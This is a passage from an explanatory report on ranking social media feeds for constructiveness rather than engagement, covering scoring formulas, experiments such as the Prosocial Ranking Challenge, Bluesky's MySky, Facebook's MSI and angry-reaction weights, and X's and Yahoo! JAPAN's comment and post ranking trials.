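| Toxicity, insult, identity attack, threat | Toxicity | 0 | −1/8 each |

Moral outrage has a small weight because it shares a single penalty with alienation and scapegoating, whose scores overlap with it. A post with the maximum score for outrage and zero for the other two loses 0.06, a third of what a perfect reasoning score adds. The weights in the toxicity group aren't reduced for overlap. A post with one crude insult will probably score high on both "toxicity" and "insult", which can lower its total by 0.25, more than any single constructive attribute can add.

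This example uses hypothetical group averages for an angry post with good arguments, a cheerful insult and a bland post.

| Post | Constructive | Persuasion | Toxicity | Plain average | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry but reasoned | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Cheerful insult | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Bland | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The plain average ranks the insult above the bland post. This can happen if the insult describes a lovely evening among friends, because the classifiers may give it high scores for affinity and personal story. Subtraction moves the insult to last place, but it also removes the angry post's lead over the bland post, which says almost nothing.

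A smaller penalty would have been enough here. If each negative group had a penalty weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the angry post would score 0.46, the bland post 0.30 and the insult 0.25. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.5 gives this order, and any weight above 0.5 puts the bland post first. A milder insult would need a heavier penalty to fall as far, so a designer has to decide how many reasonable angry posts to demote for each extra insult demoted.

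### Reordering, replacing and inserting

Both Jigsaw-based rankers take a slate, the batch of posts fetched at one time, and sort the posts by score without adding or removing any. A user who scrolls to the end of the slate therefore sees everything the platform picked. The method also works on comments and replies, which the other three rankers did not change.

Reranking moved posts almost as far as a random shuffle would. According to Stray and colleagues, the average post moved by about 30% of the slate's length, or 15 places in a slate of 50, compared with about 17 places in a random shuffle. But the platform had still chosen all 50 posts, largely for their predicted engagement. If they were all hostile arguments, reranking could only put the most civil ones first.

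Replacing avoids this by swapping some posts for others from outside the slate. The Diverse Approval ranker replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker replaced the most political fifth of each slate with posts that might surprise partisans, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It alternated between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts.

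Challenging Stereotypes also combined its scores differently, by taking the higher of the two. One score measured how far a post defied political stereotypes. The other compared the post and its source with the user's own views, and was higher when the user would probably agree with one but not the other. A post could therefore rank highly by doing well on only one score, whereas a sum would have favoured posts that did fairly well on both.

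Replacing posts can change the tone of the political content in a feed without changing the amount. But a removed post may be from a friend or an account the user chose to follow, and the user has no way of knowing it was there.

Inserting leaves the existing posts in place and adds new ones between them. The Add News ranker drew on 95 outlets that NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two rating services, both considered reliable. It weighted its selection half to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. To match the news to a user's interests, it randomly sampled 50 posts from the user's recent feeds and found the five most similar news posts for each. The news posts that turned up most often joined a queue in random order, and were limited to 15% of what the user saw in a day.

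The matching step didn't preserve the political balance. If someone's feed is full of subjects that right-leaning outlets cover most, the news Add News selects for them could lean right.

Diverse Approval also inserted posts when politics made up less than 15% of a slate. Stray and colleagues wanted every user to receive a minimum dose of the treatment, which makes sense in an experiment. In a real product, the rule would push politics on people who had arranged their feeds to avoid it. The rule seldom mattered here because most participants already saw more than the minimum.

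Rankers that replace or insert posts need a fresh stock of them, which a ranker that only reorders does not. After the November 2024 election, the Diverse Approval team cut the maximum age of its posts from five days to one, because posts from before the result looked out of date. In January 2025 the program that scored new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed for about two weeks, and users received posts more than three days old.

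### The limits of a browser extension

The researchers worked from outside the platforms, through a browser extension, which restricted all three operations. The extension had to collect a slate of posts before it could show anything. On X and Reddit the slate held 50 posts. Facebook sends posts five at a time, and waiting for 50 would have taken too long, so the extension reordered the first 10 there and then another 35 in the background. Even the most constructive post in the second batch could rise no higher than eleventh place. On every site, posts beyond the slate stayed in the platform's order.

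The rankers left advertisements in place, along with photos and videos that had no caption, because the classifiers read only text. When a platform supplied a written description of an image, the extension added it to the post's text. This helped on Facebook, which often generates such descriptions with AI. But a ranker like this would have little text to score on a feed made up mostly of short videos.

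The rankers also had to respond within half a second, which they did more than 95% of the time. But the extension had to collect the posts first, so on most platforms users, including those in the control group, waited one to two seconds in total. Stray and colleagues raised the delay gradually over each user's first two weeks so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't drive people away. A platform could avoid most of this wait by scoring posts as people publish them.

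Extensions can't search the platform's full stock of posts, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. As Greenwood and Garg explain, most can only rerank what the platform has already selected. Demoting bad posts is therefore easier than promoting good ones, many of which never reach the browser. The three rankers that added posts drew them from lists of chosen sources, which can supply a governor's statement but not a thoughtful post by a user's cousin that the platform left out.

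Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, removes this obstacle by letting anyone build a feed. When a user opens such a feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's server, which returns an ordered list of posts. Bluesky puts no restrictions on the list and gives outside developers access to Bluesky's posts, so they can control the whole process from the first selection to the final order. The drawbacks for research are that Bluesky is small, with about a million daily users in October 2025, and that the people who try an unusual feed there have chosen to.

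### Blending with predicted engagement

A feed ranked only by constructiveness could fill up with courteous posts on subjects that don't interest the user, and few people would come back to it. Designers therefore usually keep in the ranking some measure of what the user is likely to enjoy.

MySky, a feed on Bluesky, lets each user decide how much. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, built it with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, reported over 60,000 daily active users on 28 August 2026.

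The system first collects posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts by authors or on topics the user has shown interest in, and popular posts from the rest of the network. It then gives each post two main scores. The first is the predicted chance that the user will like, share or comment on it. The second is for constructiveness, which rises with qualities such as reasoning and compassion and falls with scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the two scores have equal weight by default. A final step penalises repeated authors and topics so that no single author or topic dominates the feed.

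The next table shows how changing the weights on constructiveness and engagement could affect the three posts. The two weights add up to 1. The constructiveness scores are the ones calculated with subtraction in the earlier example, and the engagement scores are invented.

| Post | Constructiveness | Engagement | Blend, 20% engagement | Blend, 50% | Blend, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry but reasoned | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
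| Cheerful insult | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Bland | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Including engagement in the score breaks the tie between the angry post and the bland one in favour of the angry post, which is probably the better result. It also moves the insult up. The insult passes the bland post once engagement has more than 43% of the weight, so it ranks second when the weights are equal, and it ranks first when engagement has more than 60%.

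However, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If predicted engagement varies only from 0.02 to 0.06 while constructiveness varies from 0.1 to 0.7, a half-and-half blend will rank posts almost entirely by constructiveness. The two scores need a similar spread for a slider set to 50% to work as a user would expect. Likewise, in the plain average of the six attributes, the ones that vary most from post to post affect the score most.

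DiResta and Kramer (2026) stress in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* how much power default settings have. This applies to MySky too, since users who never open the settings get the default. Stray and colleagues' experiment didn't test a half-and-half blend, so its results don't show how MySky affects its users' feelings about the other party.

MySky must soon change its scoring because its constructiveness score builds on classifiers from the Perspective API, which is about to close, as *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains. In September, AT Protocol described a planned scorer that would use a language model to rate posts against a prompt written by the user, and the same method might replace the old classifiers. Tech and Social Cohesion also describe a longer-term plan to consider who responds well to a post and where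 those people sit in the network, which would bring MySky closer to diverse approval.

In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray invites other developers to "steal" the code, which is public. Running a copy costs thousands of dollars a month because the system must process every new post on the network. The project therefore also offers its scores and candidate posts as an online service.

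Sliders let users adjust only the qualities that the designer thought of. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system, also for Bluesky, built at Princeton University and EPFL. Users describe the feed they want in ordinary language, then choose its sources of posts, write prompts for what to include or leave out, and set ranking priorities. They can revise any of this later. One person might ask for local politics without name-calling, and another for news about immigration from people who work at the border.

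Bluesky itself has moved in this direction with Attie, an app for customising feeds with AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that Attie should eventually let people create their own social apps.

Such systems serve whatever preferences users state, and these needn't be prosocial. Someone could ask Bonsai for the funniest posts ridiculing Republicans.

### When one group takes every top place

All the formulas so far score each post separately, so the top ten posts can all please the same people. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 people and ten places. Sixty people approve of one set of ten comments, and the other forty approve of a different set of ten. Ranking by the number of approvals fills all ten places with the first set, so the forty see nothing they agree with.

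Diverse approval can fail in a similar way. Suppose three conservatives and three liberals are choosing three comments. One moderate from each side likes the same three comments, so each of these has a minimum approval of one in three across the two sides. The other two conservatives both like a different comment, and the other two liberals both like another, but nobody else likes either one, so both have a minimum approval of zero. The minimum rule therefore selects the moderates' three comments, and the other four people get none they like.

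Revel and colleagues propose a constraint from the theory of elections called justified representation. With n users and k places for comments, every group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment must include someone who approves of at least one of the k comments chosen. With 100 users and ten places, this applies to any such group of ten or more. The method needs no labels for party or race, because it identifies groups from the approvals, and the groups can differ from one discussion to the next.

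The rule is easy to check. A selection fails if n/k or more users approve of the same comment but don't approve of any chosen comment.

The requirement is weaker than proportional representation. In the example with 100 people, one comment from the minority's set is enough, although a proportional split would give the minority four. A platform maximizing the total score would therefore choose nine comments from the majority's set and one from the minority's.

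### The cost in score

To measure how much the constraint lowers the total score, Revel and colleagues divide the best total without it by the best total with it. A ratio of 1 means the constraint doesn't lower the total. For example, ten comments with 60 approvals each have a total of 600. If the constraint requires replacing one of them with a comment that has 40 approvals, the total falls to 580 and the ratio is 600/580, or about 1.03.

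In the six-person example, the constraint lowers the total score much more. It requires one comment for the two remaining conservatives and one for the two remaining liberals, and both score 0 under the minimum rule. The total falls from 1 to 1/3, a factor of 3. This is the worst case for diverse approval, where the constraint can reduce the total by a factor as large as the number of places. For classifiers that score only the text, the reduction has no upper limit, because the highest-scoring comments may be ones that nobody approves of.

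The loss in total score is smaller if users fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members approve of. With g such groups, the platform can reserve one of the k places for each group's comment and fill the other k − g with the highest-scoring comments. Those k − g comments keep at least (k − g)/k of the original total, so the original total is at most k/(k − g) times the new one. For two groups, that limit is 1.33 with eight places and 1.04 with fifty.

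Revel and colleagues then tested the constraint on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a service that collects people's opinions and lets them vote on each other's. The two sessions had about 300 participants each and ten questions in total. For each question, the researchers used three methods to choose eight comments each, with and without the constraint.

| Comments ranked by | Questions where the ranking met the constraint unaided | Users with no comment they approve of, before | After | Price |
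|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Minimum approval across left, centre and right | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Constructive attributes | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

A price of 1.05 means that the total score fell by about 5%, and a price of 1.18 means that it fell by about 15%. The gains in representation look large compared with these losses, at least for the first two rankings.

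The figure of 1.18 overstates the loss in score for constructive attributes. Ranking by those attributes alone already met the constraint on all ten questions, so the true figure was 1, meaning no loss. The extra loss came from a shortcut the researchers used because finding the best selection exactly can take too long on a large platform. Their program first picks comments to cover unrepresented groups, regardless of score, and then fills the remaining places with the highest scorers. A platform could check the ordinary top eight first and leave them alone if they pass. This would have avoided the loss here, but would also have missed the small drop from 4% to 2%.

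The shortcut could be a problem for prosocial ranking. If a large group likes both a reasoned comment and an insult, the program may pick the insult because slightly more people approve of it. An exact solution would include the comment with the better score, as long as it still satisfied the constraint.

The results also depend on predicted votes, because participants voted on only a few comments and Remesh predicted the rest. Revel and colleagues suspect that the predictions may favour longer comments, which also tend to score higher for constructive attributes, so the third ranking may look more representative than it was. On a social platform, the approvals would have to come from likes or upvotes, which can mean something other than agreement. The researchers reranked old comments and didn't show the new selections to anyone.

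The constraint applies to which comments make the top eight, but not to their order, so a selection that satisfies it can still leave a group represented only at the bottom. The constraint also suits a comment section, where everyone sees the same list, better than a personalised feed. If each user sees a different list, the platform must first decide whose approval counts: the user's own, that of the people they follow, or everyone's.

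## What platforms have tried and what it cost in engagement

Companies judge a new ranking partly by its effect on engagement, because people who visit less see fewer advertisements. They seldom publish their tests of new rankings. Much of what outsiders know comes from internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Yahoo! JAPAN and X have published descriptions of their own smaller projects.

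### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and relatives, and would give less space to publishers and businesses. The announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, by the head of the feed (Mosseri, 2018), gave examples of posts it would favour, such as a friend asking for advice or a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

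Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook intended its new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to reverse the decline.

Facebook measured MSI with a points system. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN Business, gives the values at launch:

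| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger who commented "You people make me sick" therefore added 9 points (the 30 for a significant comment × 0.3), the same as if they had left a kind comment of that length.

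The team chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, as well as what they find meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the surveys didn't seem to cover the content of posts or comments.

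### Results of the 2018 change

The change slowed the fall in comments, and in tests in August 2018 it mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 in which researchers reported more time spent looking at the feed, along with higher revenue. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, or if the two findings cover different periods.

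*People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported a fall in time spent on Facebook only 20 days after the announcement. Since Mosseri had said the change would take months, earlier adjustments probably explain much of the fall.

The benefits were uneven and may not have lasted. By April 2018 the emphasis on meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September Facebook had switched to a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased visits.

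Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula favoured. In a November 2018 memo, a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. Publishers and political parties told the company that they had made their posts more negative in response to the change. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said that the quality of their feeds had declined.

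Facebook had better evidence for the new formula's effect on engagement than for its effect on anger. It could measure engagement by comparing users who had the new formula with users who didn't, whereas the findings about anger came mostly from correlations, surveys and complaints. BuzzFeed, one of the loudest critics, had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the formula. But the complaints are also consistent with the points system, which gave hostile comments full credit.

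Some effects were positive. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Facebook might have kept this benefit by favouring close friends without giving so much weight to comments and reshares.

### Repairs that had to protect the metric

Facebook's data scientists later focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing its weight for civic and health information lowered the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

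Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it came with "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Such a change reduces the comments and reshares that MSI counts, so it was likely to look like a loss even if users were better off. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

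Ordinary demotions could also fail. When Facebook halved a post's score, the post usually dropped far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation, and half of that was still enough to reach the top. A penalty that divides the score works only if the scores are reasonably close together.

Facebook disputed the journalists' conclusions. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told The Wall Street Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the company had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had run three tests before launch. Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, replied to the newspaper's whole series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He denied that Facebook ignored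 inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good elsewhere. That is a reasonable general point, but he did not discuss the 2018 change or give figures for the fixes Facebook rejected.

### The angry reaction

In 2017 Facebook changed a single number in its ranking formula so that an emoji reaction counted more than a like. According to Digital Trends, the company reasoned that someone who reacts to a post is more likely to want similar posts. This made little sense for the angry face, which many people chose to express an objection. According to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, Zuckerberg encouraged users to choose it for posts they disliked.

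The weight of an angry reaction, measured in likes, fell in stages:

| Date | Weight |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| About October 2020 | 0 |

The 2018 figure, from The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, is uncertain. Metz cites an employee's note from December 2019, when all reactions reportedly still had the same weight. The employee also warned that a laughing reaction to a serious post is insulting in Myanmar, so a single weight for each emoji may not suit every country.

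The weight given to an angry reaction could decide which of two posts ranked first. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 4% chance of reacting angrily to it, while another post has a 15% chance of a like and no chance of an angry reaction. If only these two actions count and a like has a weight of 1, the first post scores 0.30 when an angry reaction has a weight of 5, and 0.16 when it has a weight of 1.5. The second post scores 0.15 in both cases, so it ranks first only when the weight of an angry reaction is below 1.25.

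By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. A proposal that year to reduce the weight of reactions was dropped at the last moment. In July 2020 staff considered weights of 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction, and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

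After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not change, according to the company's data scientists as reported by Nieman Lab. This is the clearest known case of a large platform making its feed less harmful without a measured drop in activity. The public accounts don't give the size of the improvement or the smallest change in activity that the test could have detected.

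The cut also left other rewards for anger in place. A user who wrote five angry words instead of clicking the angry face would have added far more points under the launch weights. Dani Lever, a spokeswoman, said the company was still working to reduce the spread of posts that create negative experiences, including those with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. That would require a negative weight or a separate penalty, because a weight of zero only ignores the reaction.

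### Comments that opposing users like

Facebook also tested a form of diverse approval in its comment sections. Thorburn and Ovadya describe the leaked evidence in *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Nieman Lab, 2023). Comments with positive engagement from diverse audiences were higher quality, and users were "much less likely" to report them for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

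This supports the idea that approval from diverse readers can identify better comments without analysing the text. It doesn't show that reading those comments improved people's opinions of their opponents. The topic could also explain part of the difference in reports, since comments on uncontroversial topics please varied audiences more easily and contain less abuse. Comparing comments under the same post would largely remove this problem.

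Comment sections suit bridging ranking because many people see the same short list and react to it. A comment that opponents dislike can move down while the post above it stays in the feed, so the company risks less by experimenting with comments than with the main feed.

By 2026 Facebook was also predicting the quality of comments from their content. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April, lists a prediction of whether a comment "contributes positively to the conversation", taking into account whether it is relevant, insightful, entertaining and respectful in tone. Meta also predicts whether the user will like the comment and whether it will get meaningful replies, which is more likely if it asks a question. Meta doesn't mention approval from diverse groups, but it lists only some of the predictions it uses. It doesn't disclose their weights either, so we can't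 tell how much a respectful tone affects a comment's ranking.

### Yahoo! JAPAN's comment ranking

Yahoo! JAPAN built its own model to rank comments on its news site by constructiveness. Fujita, Kobayashi and Okumura explain in *Dataset Creation for Ranking Constructive News Comments* why likes and sentiment analysis weren't good enough. Comments near the top collect more likes because more people see them, and on political subjects the comments the majority agrees with get the most likes. Sentiment analysis rates "Great!" as positive, though it adds nothing to a discussion.

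Researchers collected constructiveness scores for more than 100,000 Japanese comments and found that the scores didn't always correspond to positive feedback from users. A ranking by constructiveness would therefore differ from a ranking by likes, as it must to be useful.

They also examined how to spend a limited labelling budget. A company that can afford to label 1,000 comments could label five on each of 200 articles or 100 on each of 10. Models that learn by comparing pairs of comments tended to benefit more from extra comments per article than from extra articles. This may be partly because labelling more comments per article creates more pairs to compare. Five comments form 10 pairs, so 200 articles provide 2,000 pairs, but 100 comments form 4,950 pairs, so 10 articles provide 49,500.

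The company later held an in-house competition to improve the model and used the winning entry in the commercial service. Zenbird's *Yahoo News embraces AI to break echo chamber in comments* describes another model, added to the site's "Recommended Order", that stops similar comments from clustering at the top. Scoring each comment separately can't prevent this. Unlike the representation constraint that Revel and colleagues proposed, the added model is designed to vary the comments and doesn't check whether each group of readers approves of at least one.

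### X's trial of posts that opponents like

In June 2025 X began a trial that applied the idea behind Community Notes to ordinary posts. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), the trial started with a very small number of Community Notes contributors in the United States. X had already estimated their viewpoints from their past ratings of notes.

X asked some contributors to rate a post when its early likes met certain criteria. They could also give reasons, such as the post being funny or bringing people together on a polarising subject. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives.

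The reasons could help separate posts that build understanding from jokes that merely please both sides. But a post could qualify for the trial only after attracting early likes, so a good post that the ordinary ranking had placed low might never qualify.

Social Media Today reported that the ratings did not affect how many people saw a post, although X said it might later use them to highlight posts liked by people who normally disagree. The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* quotes an update for participants dated 24 July 2025. There is no public sign that the trial has since changed the main ranking. Mick's list of what the code rewarded in early December 2026 does not include approval across viewpoints.

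### What was running in late 2026

The code X published still ranked the "For You" feed by predicted engagement. In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) dates the release of the working weights to 13 August.

Several changes X made that year could make its feed less hostile. In July it made users' posts more visible to their "mutuals", the people they follow who also follow them. Nikita Bier, then head of product, said that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). Mick reports that by December a predicted reply between mutuals counted for 20 points, whereas an ordinary reply counted for 5 in the August release. Facebook's 2018 formula similarly gave less credit to interactions between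 strangers. Both systems give a quarrel between friends as much credit as a friendly exchange.

Mick also found that once X labels a post as an insult aimed at people, it stops showing the post to users who don't follow the author. This probably protects many targets of abuse, but the author's followers, who are the most likely to enjoy the insult, can still see it.

The penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December, but the weight of a like rose by a larger proportion, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore cancelled about 86 equally probable likes in August but only about 79 in December.

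One feature, called "negativity", was in the code but switched off. According to Mick, it would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if reposts exceeded 7% of likes, or if an unusually large number of people clicked its links. X may have noticed that people often repost alarming posts without liking them, but people do the same with flood warnings and appeals for missing children, and the rule would demote those too. The two hypothetical posts about the immigration bill in the first section would both exceed the 7% limit, with 10 reposts per 100 likes for the measured post and 50 for the inflammatory one. Both would lose 70% of their score, so the inflammatory post would stay ahead.

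Elon Musk said in October that X was also working on better predictions of viewing time and of whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article is probably a better sign of interest than an angry reply, but it is still engagement, and people can read something to the end because it horrifies them.

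The published weights explain only part of this behaviour. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, points out that the code for a version built around a large trained model reveals less than older code did, because any preferences are now inside the model. If populist posts get more replies, the model can learn to favour them even if no line of code mentions politics.

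Facebook's main feed also ranks posts by predicting what each user will do. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a small model first picks about 500 posts from friends, groups and pages. The system then predicts, for example, whether the user will scroll past each post, interact with its author, or follow a link and stay on the linked site. Users can click "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily change the scores of similar posts. Meta's published examples don't include predicting whether a post is constructive or whether opposing groups value it.

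The large companies applied prosocial measures mainly to comments and notes. MySky uses such measures to rank posts and lets users choose the balance between engagement and constructiveness, but it has far fewer users.

### The frontier between engagement and social outcomes

Whether a better feed must cost engagement depends partly on how good the present ranking is. Imagine that a platform has tested five rankings, with these invented results:

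| Ranking | Minutes per user per day | Hostile posts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 14 |
| B | 30 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 8 |
| D | 28 | 5 |
| E | 27 | 7 |

C is a better choice than B because it has fewer hostile posts for the same number of minutes, and D is better than E on both measures. A, C and D form the frontier, the set of rankings that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Moving from C to D reduces hostility further but also reduces time spent by two minutes a day.

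A platform that cared only about minutes and knew the effect of every ranking would choose A. Real platforms don't know these effects, so they can end up at B. Facebook set its MSI weights in a hurry and used them for billions of people, and it kept the angry-reaction weight high for years after staff questioned it. Engineers also tune feeds to raise predicted clicks and comments, which are rough substitutes for the activity the company wants. A platform that doesn't measure hostility won't notice that C is better than B.

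New technology, such as classifiers that recognise reasoning or compassion, can also move the frontier.

Even a platform that starts with the most engaging ranking may be able to improve its feed cheaply. Suppose it ranks by engagement + λ × quality, where λ is the weight on quality, and starts with λ at 0. If engagement is at its maximum there and changes smoothly with the weight, small changes follow these approximations, where a and b are constants:

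Loss of engagement ≈ a × λ²

Gain in quality ≈ b × λ

With a tenth of the weight, a platform then gets a tenth of the quality gain but only a hundredth of the engagement loss, because the first posts to change places have almost equal engagement scores. As λ grows, the platform has to move up posts that users find much less engaging, and the engagement loss grows faster than the quality gain. The calculation doesn't give the size of a or b, so only experiments can show how much quality a platform can gain before the loss matters.

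### An experiment that hid toxic posts

The best-known experiment on how removing hostility affects engagement is *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Jesse McCrosky and Mateusz Stalinski. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly selected participants. They spent less time on social media and saw fewer advertisements than the control group, and their own writing also became less toxic.

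Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that toxic content increases engagement, which correlations alone can't show. The result also gives companies a financial reason to tolerate toxicity, since they lose advertising views when it disappears.

A survey experiment by the same researchers suggested that toxicity makes people curious, and that engagement doesn't necessarily reflect what is good for users. For example, someone may open a long argument out of curiosity and then regret it. A Facebook researcher expressed a similar view in an internal report from December 2019, quoted by CBS News, writing that many things that generate engagement "leave users divided and depressed".

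The loss of engagement in the experiment may not apply to every prosocial ranking, because hiding toxic posts removes content, while a ranking can replace it with something interesting. Cutting the weight given to angry reactions had no measured effect on activity, perhaps because it changed the order of posts and left users plenty to look at. With the five rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, users spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X.

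### Short-term engagement and long-term retention

Minutes per day are only one measure of success. A company also needs retention, meaning that people come back next month and next year, and a ranking can improve one of these measures while worsening the other.

Suppose one feed holds people for 40 minutes a day, but 2% of its users leave each month. A calmer feed holds them for 36 minutes and loses 1% a month. In a two-week test, the calmer feed looks about 10% worse. But its smaller losses add up:

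Daily minutes per original user after t months = 40 × 0.98ᵗ or 36 × 0.99ᵗ

The calmer feed overtakes the other feed during the eleventh month. It takes about 22 months to make up all the minutes lost before then. A manager with quarterly targets might well reject it, even though it would be better for the company in the long run.

Thorburn and Ovadya report that people who work at platforms have sometimes seen engagement drop after a well-intended change, then slowly recover and end up higher, but that companies usually cancel the test before engagement recovers. This is second-hand testimony without figures, and people may be more likely to remember the changes after which engagement recovered. Early gains can also fade. Facebook's 2018 Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) change at first increased the number of daily users, but a year later it no longer produced more visits.

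The broadest review of industry experience is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. It grew out of a one-day workshop for experts from companies and universities. Non-engagement signals, such as ratings of a post's quality or users' answers to surveys about it, are any signals other than predicted clicks, likes and viewing time.

Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, which helps explain why nearly every platform does it. A feed that ignored engagement would probably lose users. They also found that platforms can increase retention further by adding other signals, including measures of quality and surveys that ask users whether they want to see particular posts. These signals may help by identifying posts that get a reaction today but make people less likely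 to return.

They also concluded that engagement from a diverse set of users is an effective sign of quality, which matches Facebook's findings about comments. Few people use the controls that platforms offer for adjusting a feed, but those people's choices agree well with the measures of quality and the survey answers. A platform could therefore use the choices of the few who press "Show less" to adjust everyone's feed.

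The paper supports greater use of these signals, but it had to rely on evidence that companies allowed to become public. Companies are more willing to publish a successful change than one that lost users, so the average result of adding such signals is probably less favourable than the published cases.

Benefits to society are harder to detect than changes in retention. According to the review, ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but effects on wellbeing and polarisation are usually too small for a typical company experiment to measure. A company could therefore see a prosocial ranking reduce engagement in its daily figures without ever detecting the benefit.

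## Field experiments with feeds that carry less hostility

Companies' tests mostly track engagement and rarely measure polarisation, so most of the evidence comes from academic experiments designed to measure it. These experiments cover three outcomes: the outrage people see in their feeds, the outrage they feel while reading, and their attitudes towards the other party. One can change without the others. For example, a Democrat who sees fewer insults aimed at Republicans may feel calmer while scrolling but still rate Republicans at 25 degrees on the feeling thermometer, the same as before.

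### Changing the feed without targeting hostility

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on three experiments. Each ran for three months, involved more than 20,000 Facebook users and compared an altered feed with the ordinary one.

A team led by Andrew Guess gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their attitudes towards the other party did not change detectably.

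Guess and his colleagues also removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Those users saw much less political news and knew less about current events afterwards, but were no less polarised. Brendan Nyhan's team cut the posts that people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This exposed them to more sources from the other side and reduced the uncivil language they saw, but affective polarisation again changed little.

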